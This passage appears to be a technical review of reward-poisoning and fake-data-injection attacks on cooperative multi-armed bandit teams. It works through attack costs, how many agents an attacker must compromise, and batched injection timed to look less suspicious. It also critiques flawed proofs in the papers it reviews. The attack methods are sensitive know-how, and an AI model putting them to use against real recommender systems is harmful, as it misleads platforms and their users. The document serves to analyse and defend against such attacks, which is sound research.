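Zuo and colleagues do not calculate the cost of this overshoot, but it follows from their formulas. Each extra observation costs the attacker the rival's lead plus the margin, so the extra cost is at most M times the sum of (lead + margin) over all rivals. In the example this is 1.6 × M, or 32 for a team of 20 and 160 for a team of 100. At about 1,700 agents, the overshoot costs as much as the log T term, doubling the total. At 10,000 agents, it is 16,000 of a total of about 18,800.

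At least part of this growth is real rather than an artifact of the proof. When the whole team tries a rival arm for the first time, M unaltered rewards arrive together, and the attack rule requires the attacker to cancel them. The rough estimate of the minimum attack cost on CO-UCB rises with M for the same reason. In DPE2, only the leader explores, so the overshoot is a single pull.

The order K log T in Theorem 1 is still correct for a fixed team and a growing number of rounds. But log T grows so slowly that this order can be a poor guide to the cost for large teams. For 10,000 agents, the log T term would exceed the overshoot only after about 10²⁹ rounds. The limit also depends on the margin. At a margin of 0.3, it is 192 pulls instead of 1,727, and the overshoot already doubles the cost at 192 agents.

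Two of the other measures level off as a result. The cost per agent does not fall below 1.6, and the reward lost per unit of cost does not rise above about 18,750. Misleading a very large pooled team still costs far less than misleading the same number of separate learners, which costs 2,763 per learner.

### When rewards must stay between 0 and 1

With a hundred agents, the attacker must subtract 40 on average, which is impossible if rewards can only be 0 or 1. In the earlier example with twenty websites, eight sites sold the rival product, and the attacker subtracted 6 from one site's reward. If every reward had to be 0 or 1, the attacker would instead have to erase six of the eight sales, each at a different site. It doesn't know in advance which sites will make a sale, so it would need to control about 15 of the 20.

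Zuo and colleagues do not analyse this case, but the minimum number of agents is easy to calculate. Suppose the attacker controls a share f of the team and reports a reward of 0 whenever one of these agents pulls the rival. The agents all pull the same arm, so a share f of the rival's observations is false, and its pooled average falls to (1 − f) times its true average. To bring this below the target's average, the attacker needs

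f > 1 − (target's average / rival's average).

If there are several rivals, the best one determines the share. The table gives the smallest number of agents the attacker must control when the rival's average is 0.6.

| Agents in the team | Target's average 0.5 | Target's average 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 17 |
| 100 | 17 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 834 |

Attacking one agent is enough for a team of up to five when the target is at 0.5, but only for a single learner when the target is at 0.1. The difference between 17% and 84% also matters for defences that discard the reports of a corrupted minority, because 84% of the agents is not a minority.

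These are minimum figures, because the attack also needs a margin. For a target at 0.5 in a team of a hundred, and ignoring noise, a margin of 0.05 requires 25 agents, 0.1 requires 34, and 0.3 requires 67. Wider margins make the team give up on the rival sooner, so the leading cost of suppressing this one rival falls from about 1,040 with 25 agents to 350 with 34 and 80 with 67. An attacker can therefore reduce the cost of altering rewards by controlling more agents.

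The total cost is still flat in M, apart from the overshoot, because the team pulls the rival equally often whatever M is, and the rival's average has to fall by the same amount. But the number of agents to compromise grows in proportion to M. If each website takes the same amount of work to break into, the total work of breaking in grows in proportion to M too. The usual definition of attack cost leaves out this work and counts only the changes to rewards.

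Limits on rewards also rule out Shiliang Zuo's attack on a single UCB learner, which keeps its cost at order √(log T) with a few enormous deductions. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) proves that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker needs changes of order log T to force linear regret on UCB. The same order is enough against any algorithm whose normal regret is of order log T. UCB requires this much because a rival's false average cannot fall below 0, so UCB keeps returning to the rival until enough pulls have reduced the rival's allowance for uncertainty to about the target's average. For the CO-UCB team in the example, that takes about 69 pulls of each rival if the target's average is 0.5, and about 1,727 if it is 0.1.

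### Why raising the target's rewards costs more

A seller who wants to promote a product would more naturally praise it than disparage every competitor. *Beyond Reward Suppression* mentions Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups and refund their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews. In an attack on a bandit learner, though, the learner receives another honest reward each time it chooses the target, and this dilutes the false rewards.

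If a team of 100 agents chooses the target arm for 100,000 rounds, it makes ten million pulls. To raise the target's average reward from 0.1 to 0.6, the attacker has to add 0.5 per pull, or five million in total. This cost is linear in T. Zuo and colleagues use the same reasoning in a proof about teams whose agents have different sets of arms. If agents pull an arm in a fixed share of rounds, changing its average requires a linear cost.

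Raising the target's rewards reduces the number of agents the attacker needs. If the target's average reward is 0.1 and the rival's is 0.6, and the attacked agents report 1 for the target and 0 for the rival, then 34 agents out of 100 are enough to mislead the team, instead of 84. But the attacker has to add a total of about three million to the target's rewards over 100,000 rounds, and the cost of the attack is still linear in T.

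A small and shrinking increase in the target's average can be cheaper. *Beyond Reward Suppression* calculates the best combination for one UCB learner when the attacker plants fake records before launch and pays for each record. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the target's true average is practically 0. Raising it to a small value z takes about zT fake records. Holding the rivals below z takes about 9σ²(K − 1) log T / z². A higher z makes the first part more expensive and the second cheaper, and the sum is lowest at

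z = ( 18σ²(K − 1) log T / T )^(1/3).

The total is then of order T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3), which is sublinear because z shrinks as T grows. The paper proves that for large T no successful attack of this kind can lower this total, even in the leading constant. With σ = ½, five arms and 100,000 rounds, z is about 0.13 and the formula gives about 19,000 fake records. If the target's average is well above the lowest reward, suppression alone is enough and takes only on the order of K log T fake records. With the same settings and an average of 0.5, that is about 400.

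This suggests that the total cost of attacking a team may grow with the number of agents when the target is close to the lowest reward. The honest rewards for the target come from M agents instead of one, so the first part of the cost becomes zMT. Minimising the sum again gives a total that grows like M^(2/3), or about 22 times as much for a hundred agents as for one. This result is extrapolated from the single-learner formula, and nobody has proved it for teams.

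### Injecting fake records

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that attackers of real platforms can rarely rewrite genuine feedback. An attacker of a restaurant app, for example, can register fake accounts but can't overwrite the ratings of thousands of customers. Their attacker therefore adds fake records, each consisting of an arm and a reward within the permitted range. It can add them at any time and for any arm, including one the learner did not choose. The learner treats each record as genuine and updates that arm's average and count, as well as the round number.

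Zeng and colleagues measure cost by both the number of fake records and the total distance between the fake rewards and the true averages of their arms. Only genuine choices of the target count towards success, and both costs must grow more slowly than T.

The attack relies on what they call exponential suppression. If a rival's average lies at least 2β + margin below the target's, then with probability at least 1 − δ a UCB learner does not choose the rival again until round

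exp( N · margin² / 9σ² ),

where N is the rival's number of observations. Once N reaches 9σ² log T / margin², that round is T or later, so the learner has abandoned the rival for good. The attacker therefore waits until each rival has this many genuine observations. It then adds

N · (rival's average − ceiling) / (ceiling − lowest reward)

fake records with the lowest permitted reward, where the ceiling is again the target's average minus 2β and the margin.

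Suppose a rival averages 0.75, the ceiling is 0.25, the lowest reward is 0, and N is 346. The attacker adds 692 fake zeros to the 346 genuine records, so two thirds of the rival's records are fake. This share equals 1 − 0.25/0.75, which is the formula for the share of attacked agents with the ceiling in place of the target's average. A more natural-looking mixture of fake rewards also works if its average is below the ceiling, but it takes more records.

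A sudden flood of bad reviews may look suspicious, so Zeng and colleagues also describe an attack that sends them in small batches with a wait between batches. The attacker calculates a wait short enough that UCB doesn't return to the rival before the next batch. Both attacks have the same bounds, with a cost of order log T per rival when the margin is fixed and the target's average is far enough above the lowest reward. A more general theorem covers other algorithms that rarely choose an arm once its average stays below the best, including Thompson sampling and ε-greedy.

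The printed theorems do not directly cover purchases or clicks, although the paper is meant to address this kind of feedback. They require the lowest permitted reward to be at least 3β(1) plus a margin below the target's true average, where β(1) is the noise allowance for a single observation. For rewards of 0 and 1 with the usual σ = ½, 3β(1) is more than 3, so no target qualifies. Zeng and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough in practice, which is that the target's observed average at the time of injection exceeds the lowest reward by 2β plus a fixed amount. By then the target may have thousands of observations, so β may be small. But the printed cost bounds still contain 3β(1), so they give no usable figure for such rewards.

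Their experiments show that the attacks can work on this kind of feedback. The learner chose among ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with rewards of 0 or 1, and the attacker promoted the least popular film. With a margin of 0.3 and batches of at most ten records, both attacks made UCB choose this film 99.68% of the time over a million rounds, averaged over 20 runs. Nearly all the remaining rounds were genuine observations of the other nine films, about 346 for each.

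Adding the same number of fake records for each film at random times achieved only 0.02%. Many of those records probably arrived after the popular films had collected too many genuine ratings for the fakes to outweigh. The attacker therefore needs to know when the learner has enough data on a rival film, as well as how many records to add.

### Counting records or counting agents

Zeng and colleagues study a single learner, but a CO-UCB team resembles one because its agents share a record. The number of fake records needed to suppress a rival depends on the pooled average and the pooled count, so it also should not change with M until the overshoot becomes large. How many agents the attacker needs depends on how many records each agent can submit.

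For the team of a hundred with averages of 0.5 and 0.6 and a margin of 0.1, a third of the rival's observations have to be false, ignoring noise, or about 576 of 1,727. If the system accepts one reward per agent per round, these have to come from 34 agents. If one compromised site can submit records for visitors who never existed, it could supply all 576. The same can happen in federated learning if the server accepts an agent's claim about how many observations it averaged. A cap on the number of records from each agent would force the attacker to compromise more agents, but would not by itself prevent the attack.

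The paper does not prove this for teams. Its analysis leaves out user identities and assumes a learner that accepts all feedback without filtering or auditing. Zeng and colleagues leave to future work attacks by several users and anomaly-detection defences.

Their proofs also assume that genuine feedback about an arm arrives only when the learner chooses it. Genuine feedback from other sources would dilute the fake records. If the amount of this feedback grows more slowly than T, the attack cost can remain sublinear, but if it arrives at a steady rate, the cost may become linear. In a homogeneous CO-UCB team, the feedback dwindles because all agents abandon the rival arm together. But agents that cannot choose the target may keep pulling its rivals and sending genuine rewards to the rest of the team.

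## What changes when agents have different options?

In a heterogeneous team, the cost of promoting a single target arm can grow in proportion to T, because agents that do not have the target keep choosing competing arms and sharing honest rewards for them. Zuo and colleagues prove this for teams running CO-UCB. They also show that an attacker can still do a lot of damage at low cost by trying to make as many agents as possible suffer linear regret, instead of promoting a common target.

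In this model, each agent has at least two arms, and its regret is measured against the best of them, called its local best arm. The attacker knows which arms each agent has.

### Why promoting one arm can cost a linear amount

Suppose site 1 stocks products 1, 2 and 3, which sell to 60%, 50% and 30% of visitors, and site 2 stocks only products 1 and 2. The attacker wants site 1 to display product 3. If both sites stocked product 3, the leading term of the cost of attacking CO-UCB would be about 1,200 over 100,000 rounds, with α = 3 and a margin of 0.1. Both sites would soon stop displaying the other two products, so no more unaltered rewards for them would arrive.

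But site 2 has to display product 1 or product 2 to every visitor. The attacker can make product 1 look bad with only small total changes to its rewards, but site 2 then displays product 2 and reports an average reward of 0.5 for it. To keep product 2's pooled estimate below product 3's 0.3, the attacker has to subtract about 0.2 from each of these rewards, or 20,000 in total over 100,000 rounds. Raising product 3's rewards at site 1 by 0.2 per round requires the same total change.

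Proposition 1 makes this argument precise. Consider the last round in which agent 1 pulls the target. The target's index must then be at least as high as each rival's, which requires

The total change to the target's rewards divided by the target's number of pulls, plus the same ratio for the rival, is at least the rival's lead minus the noise allowances.

After t rounds, agent 2 has pulled one of the two rivals at least t/2 times, and a successful attack makes agent 1 pull the target almost t times. Both denominators therefore grow in proportion to t, so at least one of the total changes must too. The published proof assumes a lead of at least 4 and σ = ½, which keeps the right-hand side above 1. The same conclusion holds for a smaller lead over a longer run, because the noise allowances shrink towards zero.

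Some agents without the target do not cause this problem. If site 2 stocked product 1 and a product 4 that sells to 10% of visitors, the attacker could make product 1 look worse than product 4. Site 2 would switch to product 4, whose rewards do not affect site 1's choice. The cost therefore depends on whether the attacker can divert the other agents to harmless arms. In *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2024) found that vulnerability also depends on the instance for learners that choose several arms at once. They gave a necessary and sufficient condition, based on the reward distributions, for an attack to be possible.

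### Agents in conflict

Proposition 2 shows that making every agent suffer linear regret can have a linear cost, even though this goal seems easier because each agent only has to avoid its local best arm. Suppose agent 1 has arms 1 and 2, agent 2 has arms 2 and 3, and lower-numbered arms are better. Agent 1 loses reward only when it pulls arm 2, and agent 2 only when it pulls arm 3. But each time agent 1 pulls arm 2, it sends agent 2 an uncorrupted reward for that arm, which is the best arm for agent 2 and so the one it must avoid.

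Misleading the two agents one after the other does not help the attacker. If the attacker starts with agent 1, arm 2 collects a number of honest observations proportional to T, which the attacker must outweigh before agent 2 will switch to arm 3. If the attacker starts with agent 2, agent 1 keeps choosing arm 1 in the meantime, and arm 1 collects a similar number of honest observations. The published proof omits sequential attacks because it assumes that both agents choose their inferior arms in almost every round.

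Under Condition 1, two agents conflict if removing both of their local best arms from each agent's set leaves either agent with no arms. The attacker then cannot mislead both agents at sublinear cost. In the example, removing arms 1 and 2 leaves agent 1 with no arms. Two agents with the same local best arm never conflict, because each has at least one other arm.

An attack on a group requires every agent to keep an arm that the attacker does not suppress. A larger group can fail this condition even when every pair of agents in it meets it. Suppose three agents have the sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}, and their local best arms are 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The attacker can suppress the best arms of any two agents and leave both with another arm, but suppressing all three best arms leaves the first agent with none.

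### Choosing the agents to mislead

Affected Agents Selection (AAS) is Zuo and colleagues' greedy algorithm for finding a large group without conflicts. It needs the arms' ranking but not their average rewards, and works as follows.

1. Sort the agents into groups by local best arm, and order the groups from largest to smallest.
2. Take the next group and provisionally add its best arm to the list of arms to suppress.
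3. If every agent selected so far and every agent in the new group still has an arm that is not on the list, accept the group and its arm. Otherwise reject both.
4. Continue until no groups remain.

Accepting whole groups also prevents agents outside the selection from undermining the attack. If all of an unselected agent's arms were on the list, it would have to keep pulling one of them and sending honest rewards for it. AAS avoids this by selecting every agent whose local best arm is on the list. The attacker must therefore choose arms to suppress so that as many agents as possible lose their best arm, without any agent in the team losing all its arms.

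A team of nine agents is a counterexample to Theorem 2, which states that AAS always selects at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible number of agents. The arms, in falling order of average reward, are A, B1, B2, B3 and Z. For each i from 1 to 3, one agent has the arms {A, Bi} and two agents have {Bi, Z}. AAS handles these groups as follows.

| Local best arm | Agents in group | Agent left without an arm | Decision |
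|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | none | accept |
| B1 | 2 | {A, B1} | reject |
| B2 | 2 | {A, B2} | reject |
| B3 | 2 | {A, B3} | reject |
| Z | 0 | none | no agents to add |

AAS selects three agents. The other six have no conflicts, because suppressing B1, B2 and B3 leaves each of them with Z. The three agents that have A continue to choose it under this attack. Six is the maximum, since any agent with {A, Bi} conflicts with both agents in the Bi group. AAS therefore finds half of the maximum, and the theorem requires at least four agents.

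As written, the algorithm also adds Z to the suppressed arms in the last row, because an empty group passes the test. The next stage would then have no agent to attack for Z, so an implementation has to skip empty groups. Skipping them does not change the number of selected agents.

The ratio can be much worse. Suppose n agents have the option sets {A, B1}, {A, B2}, ..., {A, Bn}, and for each i, another n − 1 agents have {Bi, Z}. AAS selects only the n agents that have A, while the maximum is n(n − 1). In a team of 100, where n = 10, AAS selects 10 agents when it could have selected 90. The maximum is n − 1 times what AAS selects, and this factor grows with n, so no fixed ratio can hold for all teams.

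### The error in the proof

The proof defines f as the largest number of conflict-free agents in a collection of groups. This function is claimed to be submodular, which would mean that adding a group to a collection never increases f by more than adding it to a subset of that collection. A counterexample uses whole groups, as AAS does, with each group named after its best arm. Adding B2 to {A} leaves f at 3, because A and B2 conflict. Adding B2 to {A, B1} raises f from 3 to 4, because B1 and B2 together outnumber A. The gain is greater for the larger collection, so f is not submodular.

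Zuo and colleagues justify the claim by noting that agents who conflict in a small collection also conflict in a larger one. That is true, but the larger collection may contain a better selection that includes none of the original agents.

If f can split groups and count individual agents, it satisfies the inequality on this team, but this does not fix the theorem. The standard 1 − 1/e guarantee is for a greedy algorithm that chooses a fixed number of items in any combination, while AAS has to reject groups that conflict with its earlier choices.

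A better greedy rule is unlikely to restore a fixed guarantee. In a graph where each arm is a point and each agent with two arms is a line between them, the attacker may not suppress both ends of any line. Selecting as many points as possible under this restriction is the maximum independent set problem, for which no fast algorithm achieves any fixed ratio on all graphs unless P = NP. The attacker's problem includes it as a special case, in which many extra agents whose options are one arm and Z give every arm nearly equal weight. When there are few arms, an attacker can check every possible set of them. There are 32 sets for five arms and about a million for twenty.

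There is no sign of a corrected version of the theorem. Hu and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the attack paper, still cite the 2023 preprint.

The guarantee that AAS comes close to misleading the maximum number of agents fails, but the attack does not depend on it. The attack's regret and cost bounds apply to whichever groups AAS returns, and the argument for them requires only that no agent loses all its arms. An attacker could replace AAS with an exhaustive search and leave the rest of the attack unchanged.

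### Choosing the agents to attack

The attacker can mislead a group of agents by tampering with only some of them. For each suppressed arm, Target Agents Selection (TAS) picks one agent to attack. Among the affected agents that have this arm as their local best, it picks the one whose best alternative outside the suppressed list has the lowest average reward.

Suppose the averages in the nine-agent team are 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B1, 0.6 for B2, 0.5 for B3 and 0.3 for Z. AAS suppresses A, and TAS attacks the agent with {A, B3}. After an attack, A's pooled estimate is low, but its allowance for uncertainty slowly grows. Once B3 has enough observations, A's index overtakes B3's before it overtakes B1's or B2's. The attacked agent is therefore the first of the three to try A again, and the false reward it receives pushes A's estimate down before the others return to A.

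Attacking the agent with {A, B1} would work poorly. The agent with {A, B3} would return to A first and share unaltered rewards, while the attacked agent would stay on B1, so the attacker could not correct the estimate of A.

In a homogeneous team, the attacker can target any agent because all agents have the same arms. In a heterogeneous team, the attacker may have to target as many agents as there are arms to suppress. Misleading the six agents that AAS misses requires attacking three agents, one for each Bi.

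### What the attack costs when the attacker knows the ranking

Zuo and colleagues call the attack with a known ranking the Oracle Attack. Earlier papers on single learners used similar names for attackers who know the exact average rewards, which is a stronger assumption. Whenever an attacked agent pulls a suppressed arm, the attacker lowers its reward until the arm's pooled estimate is at most

the lowest value of (pooled estimate − 2β − margin) among all arms outside the suppressed list.

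This pushes the arm below everything that any agent might choose instead. Theorem 3 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, and for T greater than a threshold T₀, the team's regret is at least

(smallest gap between neighbouring arms) × sum over suppressed arms of ( number of agents whose local best arm it is × T − 2α log T / margin² ).

The attack cost is at most the sum, over suppressed arms, of

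α log T / (2 · margin²) × (lead over the worst arm + margin) + T₀ + a square-root term.

For a fixed team, the attack cost is of order log T times the number of suppressed arms. The leading term does not contain the number of affected agents, so suppressing one arm can mislead any number of agents whose local best arm it is.

The threshold T₀ is the time needed before the attacked agents reliably return to the suppressed arms first. It is the solution of t / log t ≥ c_k for the suppressed arm with the largest c_k, a constant with three parts:

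- α / (2 · gap²) for each of the attacked agent's other unsuppressed arms, where the gap is the distance below its best alternative;
- α / (2 · gap²) for the smallest gap between its best alternative and a different alternative of another agent in the same group;
- α / margin² for each suppressed arm that it has.

The table applies these formulas to the nine-agent team, with α = 3, a margin of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds. It leaves out the square-root terms.

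| | AAS selection | Largest selection |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed arms | A | B1, B2, B3 |
| Affected agents | 3 | 6 |
| Attacked agents | 1 | 3 |
| Team's loss per round | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| log T terms | 1,036 | 2,072 |
| T₀ terms | about 3,700 | about 7,000 |

The largest selection also causes three times the loss here, but that result depends on these particular averages. AAS counts agents and does not account for how much each one loses, so an attacker who wanted to maximise the damage might make a different selection.

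The T₀ terms, which do not grow with T, make up most of the total in both columns. They can become very large when two alternatives are nearly equal. If B2 were only 0.01 better than B3, T₀ for the AAS selection would be about 186,000 rounds, so the theorem would not apply to a run of 100,000 rounds.

The published proof does not derive the T₀ term in the attack cost. T₀ is a number of rounds, so adding it to a cost measured in reward assumes that each early round adds at most one unit. But before T₀, several unattacked agents may pull a suppressed arm in the same round, and the attacker has to outweigh all their honest rewards. A complete bound would probably include the number of such agents. So only the log T term is clearly independent of team size, and the attack cost may be higher for a very large team.

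### Learning the ranking first

An attacker who does not know the ranking can get the agents to discover it. In the Learning-Then-Attack strategy, or LTA, the attacker first makes every arm with too few observations look attractive, so that the agents that have it try it. It stops when each arm has

L = 2 log(2K/δ) / (smallest gap)²

observations, rounded up. At that point it resets the arm's pooled estimate to the honest average, which lets the agents move on to other arms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the honest averages then put all arms in the right order, and the attacker runs AAS, TAS and the Oracle Attack. The strategy still needs some prior knowledge, since the attacker has to know the smallest gap to calculate L.

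In the nine-agent team with δ = 0.1, L is 922. The honest observations that the attacker collects make the next stage harder. When the attacked agent first pulls A again, A has at least 922 observations averaging about 0.8. To satisfy the attack rule, the attacker has to lower this average to about zero with a single deduction of about 740, even though no honest reward exceeds 1.

Theorem 4 keeps the regret bound of Theorem 3, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and adds a learning cost of

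4K log T / ( c · (smallest gap)² ) × ( best arm's lead over the worst + β(1) + b ),

where β(1) is the noise allowance for one observation and b is the highest possible average reward. Half of this amount pays for the false rewards during learning, and half for overturning the honest averages afterwards. The log T is more than the derivation requires. The proof arrives at log(2K/δ), which does not grow with T for a fixed δ.

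The constant c measures how widely the arms are available. Zuo and colleagues choose a set of agents to attack during learning and require each arm to be available to at least cM of them. The learning stage then takes at most KL/(cM) rounds. In the nine-agent team, each arm is available to at least three agents. If the attacker tampers with all nine, c is 1/3 and learning takes at most about 1,540 rounds.

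The bound on the learning cost does not depend on M if c stays the same as the team grows, but if one product is available at only one site, c is 1/M and the bound grows in proportion to M. Zuo and colleagues point out that c = 1/M is always valid as long as the attacked agents together cover all arms. This choice makes the theorem apply to every team, but the bound then depends on team size. Attacking fewer agents during learning would not obviously avoid the growth, because each false reward would have to outweigh more true ones.

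The learning term is also large in absolute terms. With b = 1, it is about 214,000 for the nine-agent team over 100,000 rounds, compared with a total loss of about 60,000 for the three agents that AAS selects. The actual cost of learning the ranking may be far below this upper bound, but the theorem does not show that it is small for a run of this length.

### What the experiment tested

To test both strategies, Zuo and colleagues reused the set-up of their homogeneous simulation, with 20 agents, 20 arms and 100,000 rounds, but gave each agent only five of the arms. The arms' average rewards differed by at least 0.1, and the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. CO-UCB ran with α = 10, and the attacker used a margin of 0.05 and δ = 0.1. They compared the Oracle Attack and LTA, each with and without AAS, and a team that was not attacked, running each case ten times.

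Both strategies caused the most regret when they used AAS. Without it, the average regret settled at a lower constant, which indicates that fewer agents had linear regret. The average attack cost fell towards zero in all cases, though it was higher at first for LTA because of its learning stage.

The attacks seem to take effect sooner than Theorem 3 guarantees. With these settings, each of an attacked agent's suppressed arms adds 4,000 to c_k. T₀ is therefore at least about 42,600 rounds if the agent has one, 91,400 if it has two, and 142,400 if it has three. If any attacked agent had three suppressed arms, the theorem did not cover the experiment.

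The comparison with and without AAS shows that selecting agents carefully increases the damage, but it does not test the 63% guarantee. Zuo and colleagues do not report how many agents AAS selected or the most it could have selected, although an exhaustive search over 20 arms could feasibly have found that maximum. They also do not explain how the attacker chose agents in the runs without AAS.

Every run had 20 agents, as in the homogeneous simulation, so the results do not show how the cost changes with the number of agents. The total number of arms and the number per agent were also fixed, so the results do not show what happens when an arm is available to only a few agents, where the bound on LTA's learning cost grows fastest.

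## Does it matter what agents share, and can checking a few rewards restore learning?

Agents that share raw rewards and agents that share running totals end up with the same averages, so a false reward misleads both teams equally. Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, concludes instead that raw sharing can multiply the effect of corruption by the number of agents. The appendix proofs show that this factor comes from how the paper counts corruption. Shi's results on checking rewards are sounder. They show that with enough guaranteed true rewards, a team can find the best arm no matter how many other rewards an attacker falsifies.

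### Three sharing protocols

Shi's attacker sees which arm each agent has chosen and then changes the reward, within a corruption budget C for the whole team. Rewards stay between 0 and 1. The team is homogeneous, its agents are honest, and messages arrive intact. The paper compares three protocols:

- **Raw rewards.** After each round, every agent broadcasts the arm it pulled and the reward it observed. Each agent adds all the rewards it receives to its own list, with equal weight.
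- **Running totals.** Each agent broadcasts its number of pulls and its sum of rewards for every arm. All agents add up these messages and work from the team's totals.
- **Recommendations only.** Each agent broadcasts the number of one arm, such as the one with its highest index, and keeps its rewards to itself.

CO-UCB uses the first protocol. UCB-TCOM, whose agents send averages, is closer to the second.

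### Multiplicity and effective corruption

Shi defines the multiplicity of an observation as the number of the team's estimates that include it. Effective corruption is the total size of the attacker's changes, with each change weighted by the multiplicity of the observation it alters.

Under raw sharing, each observation enters the lists of all M agents, so the effective corruption is MC. Under running totals, Shi treats the team's total as one shared estimate, so the multiplicity is 1 and the effective corruption is C. The effective corruption is also C when agents share only recommendations, because each reward stays with the agent that observed it.

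The learner uses this quantity to protect itself. With a single objective, the index of arm i is

average(i) + √( log(2KMT/δ) / (2 n(i)) ) + (effective corruption of arm i) / n(i),

capped at 1, where n(i) is the number of observations in the estimate. The square root allows for chance, as in ordinary UCB. The last term allows for false rewards, since changes that add up to C can move an average of n rewards by at most C/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, no arm's index is below its true average. The team then pulls an inferior arm only while twice the sum of the two allowances is at least the arm's gap. Shi adds up the allowances over all pulls and gets a team regret of order at most

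√( KMT log(KMT/δ) ) + (effective corruption) × log(MT).

Up to the logarithm, the corruption term is therefore MC when agents share raw rewards and C under the other two protocols. Shi also states a lower bound of order √(KMT) + MC for raw sharing, which would make the extra factor of M unavoidable.

Agents cannot avoid some loss of order C, whatever they share. Liu, Li and Li (2021) proved this in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* for every team algorithm that has near-optimal regret without corruption.

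### Why raw rewards and totals are equally vulnerable

Twenty websites that share raw rewards make the same choices and lose the same amount as twenty that exchange running totals, if both teams use the same index formula and tie-breaking. At the end of a round, the sites that share raw rewards all have the same list, and adding it up gives the totals that the other team exchanges. For example, if a product has 340 observations that add up to 34, every site on both teams calculates an average of 0.10.

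Shi's appendix counts the twenty identical lists as twenty estimates, but the twenty identical copies of the team's total as one "conceptual" estimate. If the definition were applied consistently, both protocols would have the same multiplicity, either M or 1.

The factor M in the regret bound comes from the proof of Lemma 2, which limits the error in an agent's average. That error depends only on the false rewards in the agent's own list, where each appears once, so an allowance of C/n is enough. The proof instead counts the copies in all the lists, which gives MC/n, a valid limit but M times larger than necessary. With the smaller allowance, raw sharing has the same regret bound as running totals.

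A team that used the larger allowance would noticeably hurt its own performance. The table shows the effect for an arm that is 0.1 worse than the best, with five arms, twenty agents, 100,000 rounds, δ = 0.1 and C = 100.

| Allowance for corruption | Most pulls of the inferior arm | Reward lost on it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,823 | 382 |
| C/n | 7,273 | 727 |
| MC/n | 54,424 | 5,442 |

The team may lose these amounts even if nobody attacks, because the allowance makes it explore more.

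This may explain Shi's simulation, which seems to support the separation. The simulation averaged 50 random instances with 20 arms, five objectives, 10,000 rounds and teams of 5, 10 or 20 agents. Regret rose with C roughly M times as steeply under raw sharing as under running totals. Agents with the same data and index formula could not have produced this difference, so the formulas probably differed. Shi does not report the allowances used in the simulation or the attacker's strategy.

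### What the lower bound proves

The proof of the lower bound uses two worlds, each with two arms. In one, arm 1 has an average reward of ½ + Δ and arm 2 has ½, and in the other the averages are swapped. When an agent pulls the better arm, the attacker changes some of the arm's 1s to 0s so that its average also appears to be ½. The attack cost is Δ per such pull on average. The agents see the same kind of data in both worlds, so they cannot tell which arm is better. Averaged over the two worlds, they pull the worse arm half the time and lose ΔMT/2.

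The attacker must falsify the other half of the pulls, which also costs ΔMT/2. Shi sets Δ to C/(8T), so the team loses MC/16, as claimed, but the attack also costs MC/16. With 100 agents, that is more than six times the attacker's budget of C. Within this budget, an attacker can only hide a gap of order C/(MT), which leads to a loss of order C. The argument therefore supports a lower bound of order C, not MC, for any of the three protocols.

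A lower bound of order MC would also contradict Shi's upper bound for running totals, because agents that receive raw rewards can add them up and follow the second protocol, whose corruption term is only of order C.

Earlier work also suggests that the factor M does not depend on whether agents share raw rewards. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues has a corruption term of order MC even though its agents send only averages to a leader. Ghaffari and colleagues later achieved a term of order C for homogeneous teams that exchange sums of rewards.

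### Recommendations without rewards

For teams that share only recommendations, Shi's proof instead understates the regret. It adds up the agents' allowances as if the whole team shared one count of observations, but each agent has only its own. With separate counts, the same calculation gives a chance term of order M√(KT), which is √M times the stated one. The corruption term can reach MC, because each agent has to allow for an attacker who uses the whole budget on its rewards. That term would fall back to C if each agent knew how much corruption its own rewards contained.

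Better recommendations might reduce the chance term, but the regret proof doesn't use them. In a later theorem, Shi leaves the loss from coordination as an unspecified term. In the simulation, regret rose with C at about the same rate as it did for running totals, with an extra loss visible when C was small. The agents needed to send only about M log T arm numbers in total.

One advantage of keeping rewards private is that a false reward directly affects only the agent that observed it, so an attacker who can reach only one agent cannot falsify the whole team's averages.

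### The learner has to know the budget

The allowance C/n protects a team only if C is at least as large as the attacker's actual budget. CO-UCB has no such allowance, so an attacker can mislead it through one agent at a cost of order log T. Switching to running totals would not prevent this.

In the earlier worked example, the full bound on the attack cost was about 4,870. A team that allowed for this much corruption might use about 118,700 of its two million pulls on an arm 0.1 worse than the best. An attacker with a larger budget could still mislead the team.

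Shi's index also requires the learner to know the amount of corruption for each arm. A learner who knows only the total, C, has to use C for every arm, which can make the corruption term K times larger.

Wang and colleagues also take C as an input to one of their algorithms, which discards arms one by one and widens its margin for error to match C. Guarantees are weaker when C is unknown and the attacker sees the learner's choices. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the regret bound stays sublinear for budgets up to nearly T if C is known, but only up to about √T if it is not. The paper shows that this limit is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, for any learner whose regret is optimal without an attack. Some algorithms don't need to know C if the attacker must act before the learner chooses.

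### What several objectives add

In Shi's full model, each pull returns d rewards instead of one, for qualities such as speed, reliability and energy use. A score function combines them into a single number, and regret measures the loss in score. The paper's example score functions are a weighted average, the lowest of the d values, and a smooth formula called log-sum-exp.

The results hold for any score that never falls when one of its inputs rises and that changes by at most L times the largest change in any input. The regret bound is multiplied by L, which is 1 for all three examples. To calculate an arm's index, an agent adds the allowance to each objective's average, caps the results at 1 and applies the score function to them. The index is therefore the highest score consistent with the data.

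Extra objectives affect the learner little, because the number of objectives, d, appears only inside a logarithm. In the example with twenty agents, going from one objective to five raises log(2dKMT/δ) from 19.1 to 20.7. Extra objectives make more difference to the attacker. The attack cost counts only the largest change in each round, so the attacker can falsify all the other objectives by the same amount without adding to it.

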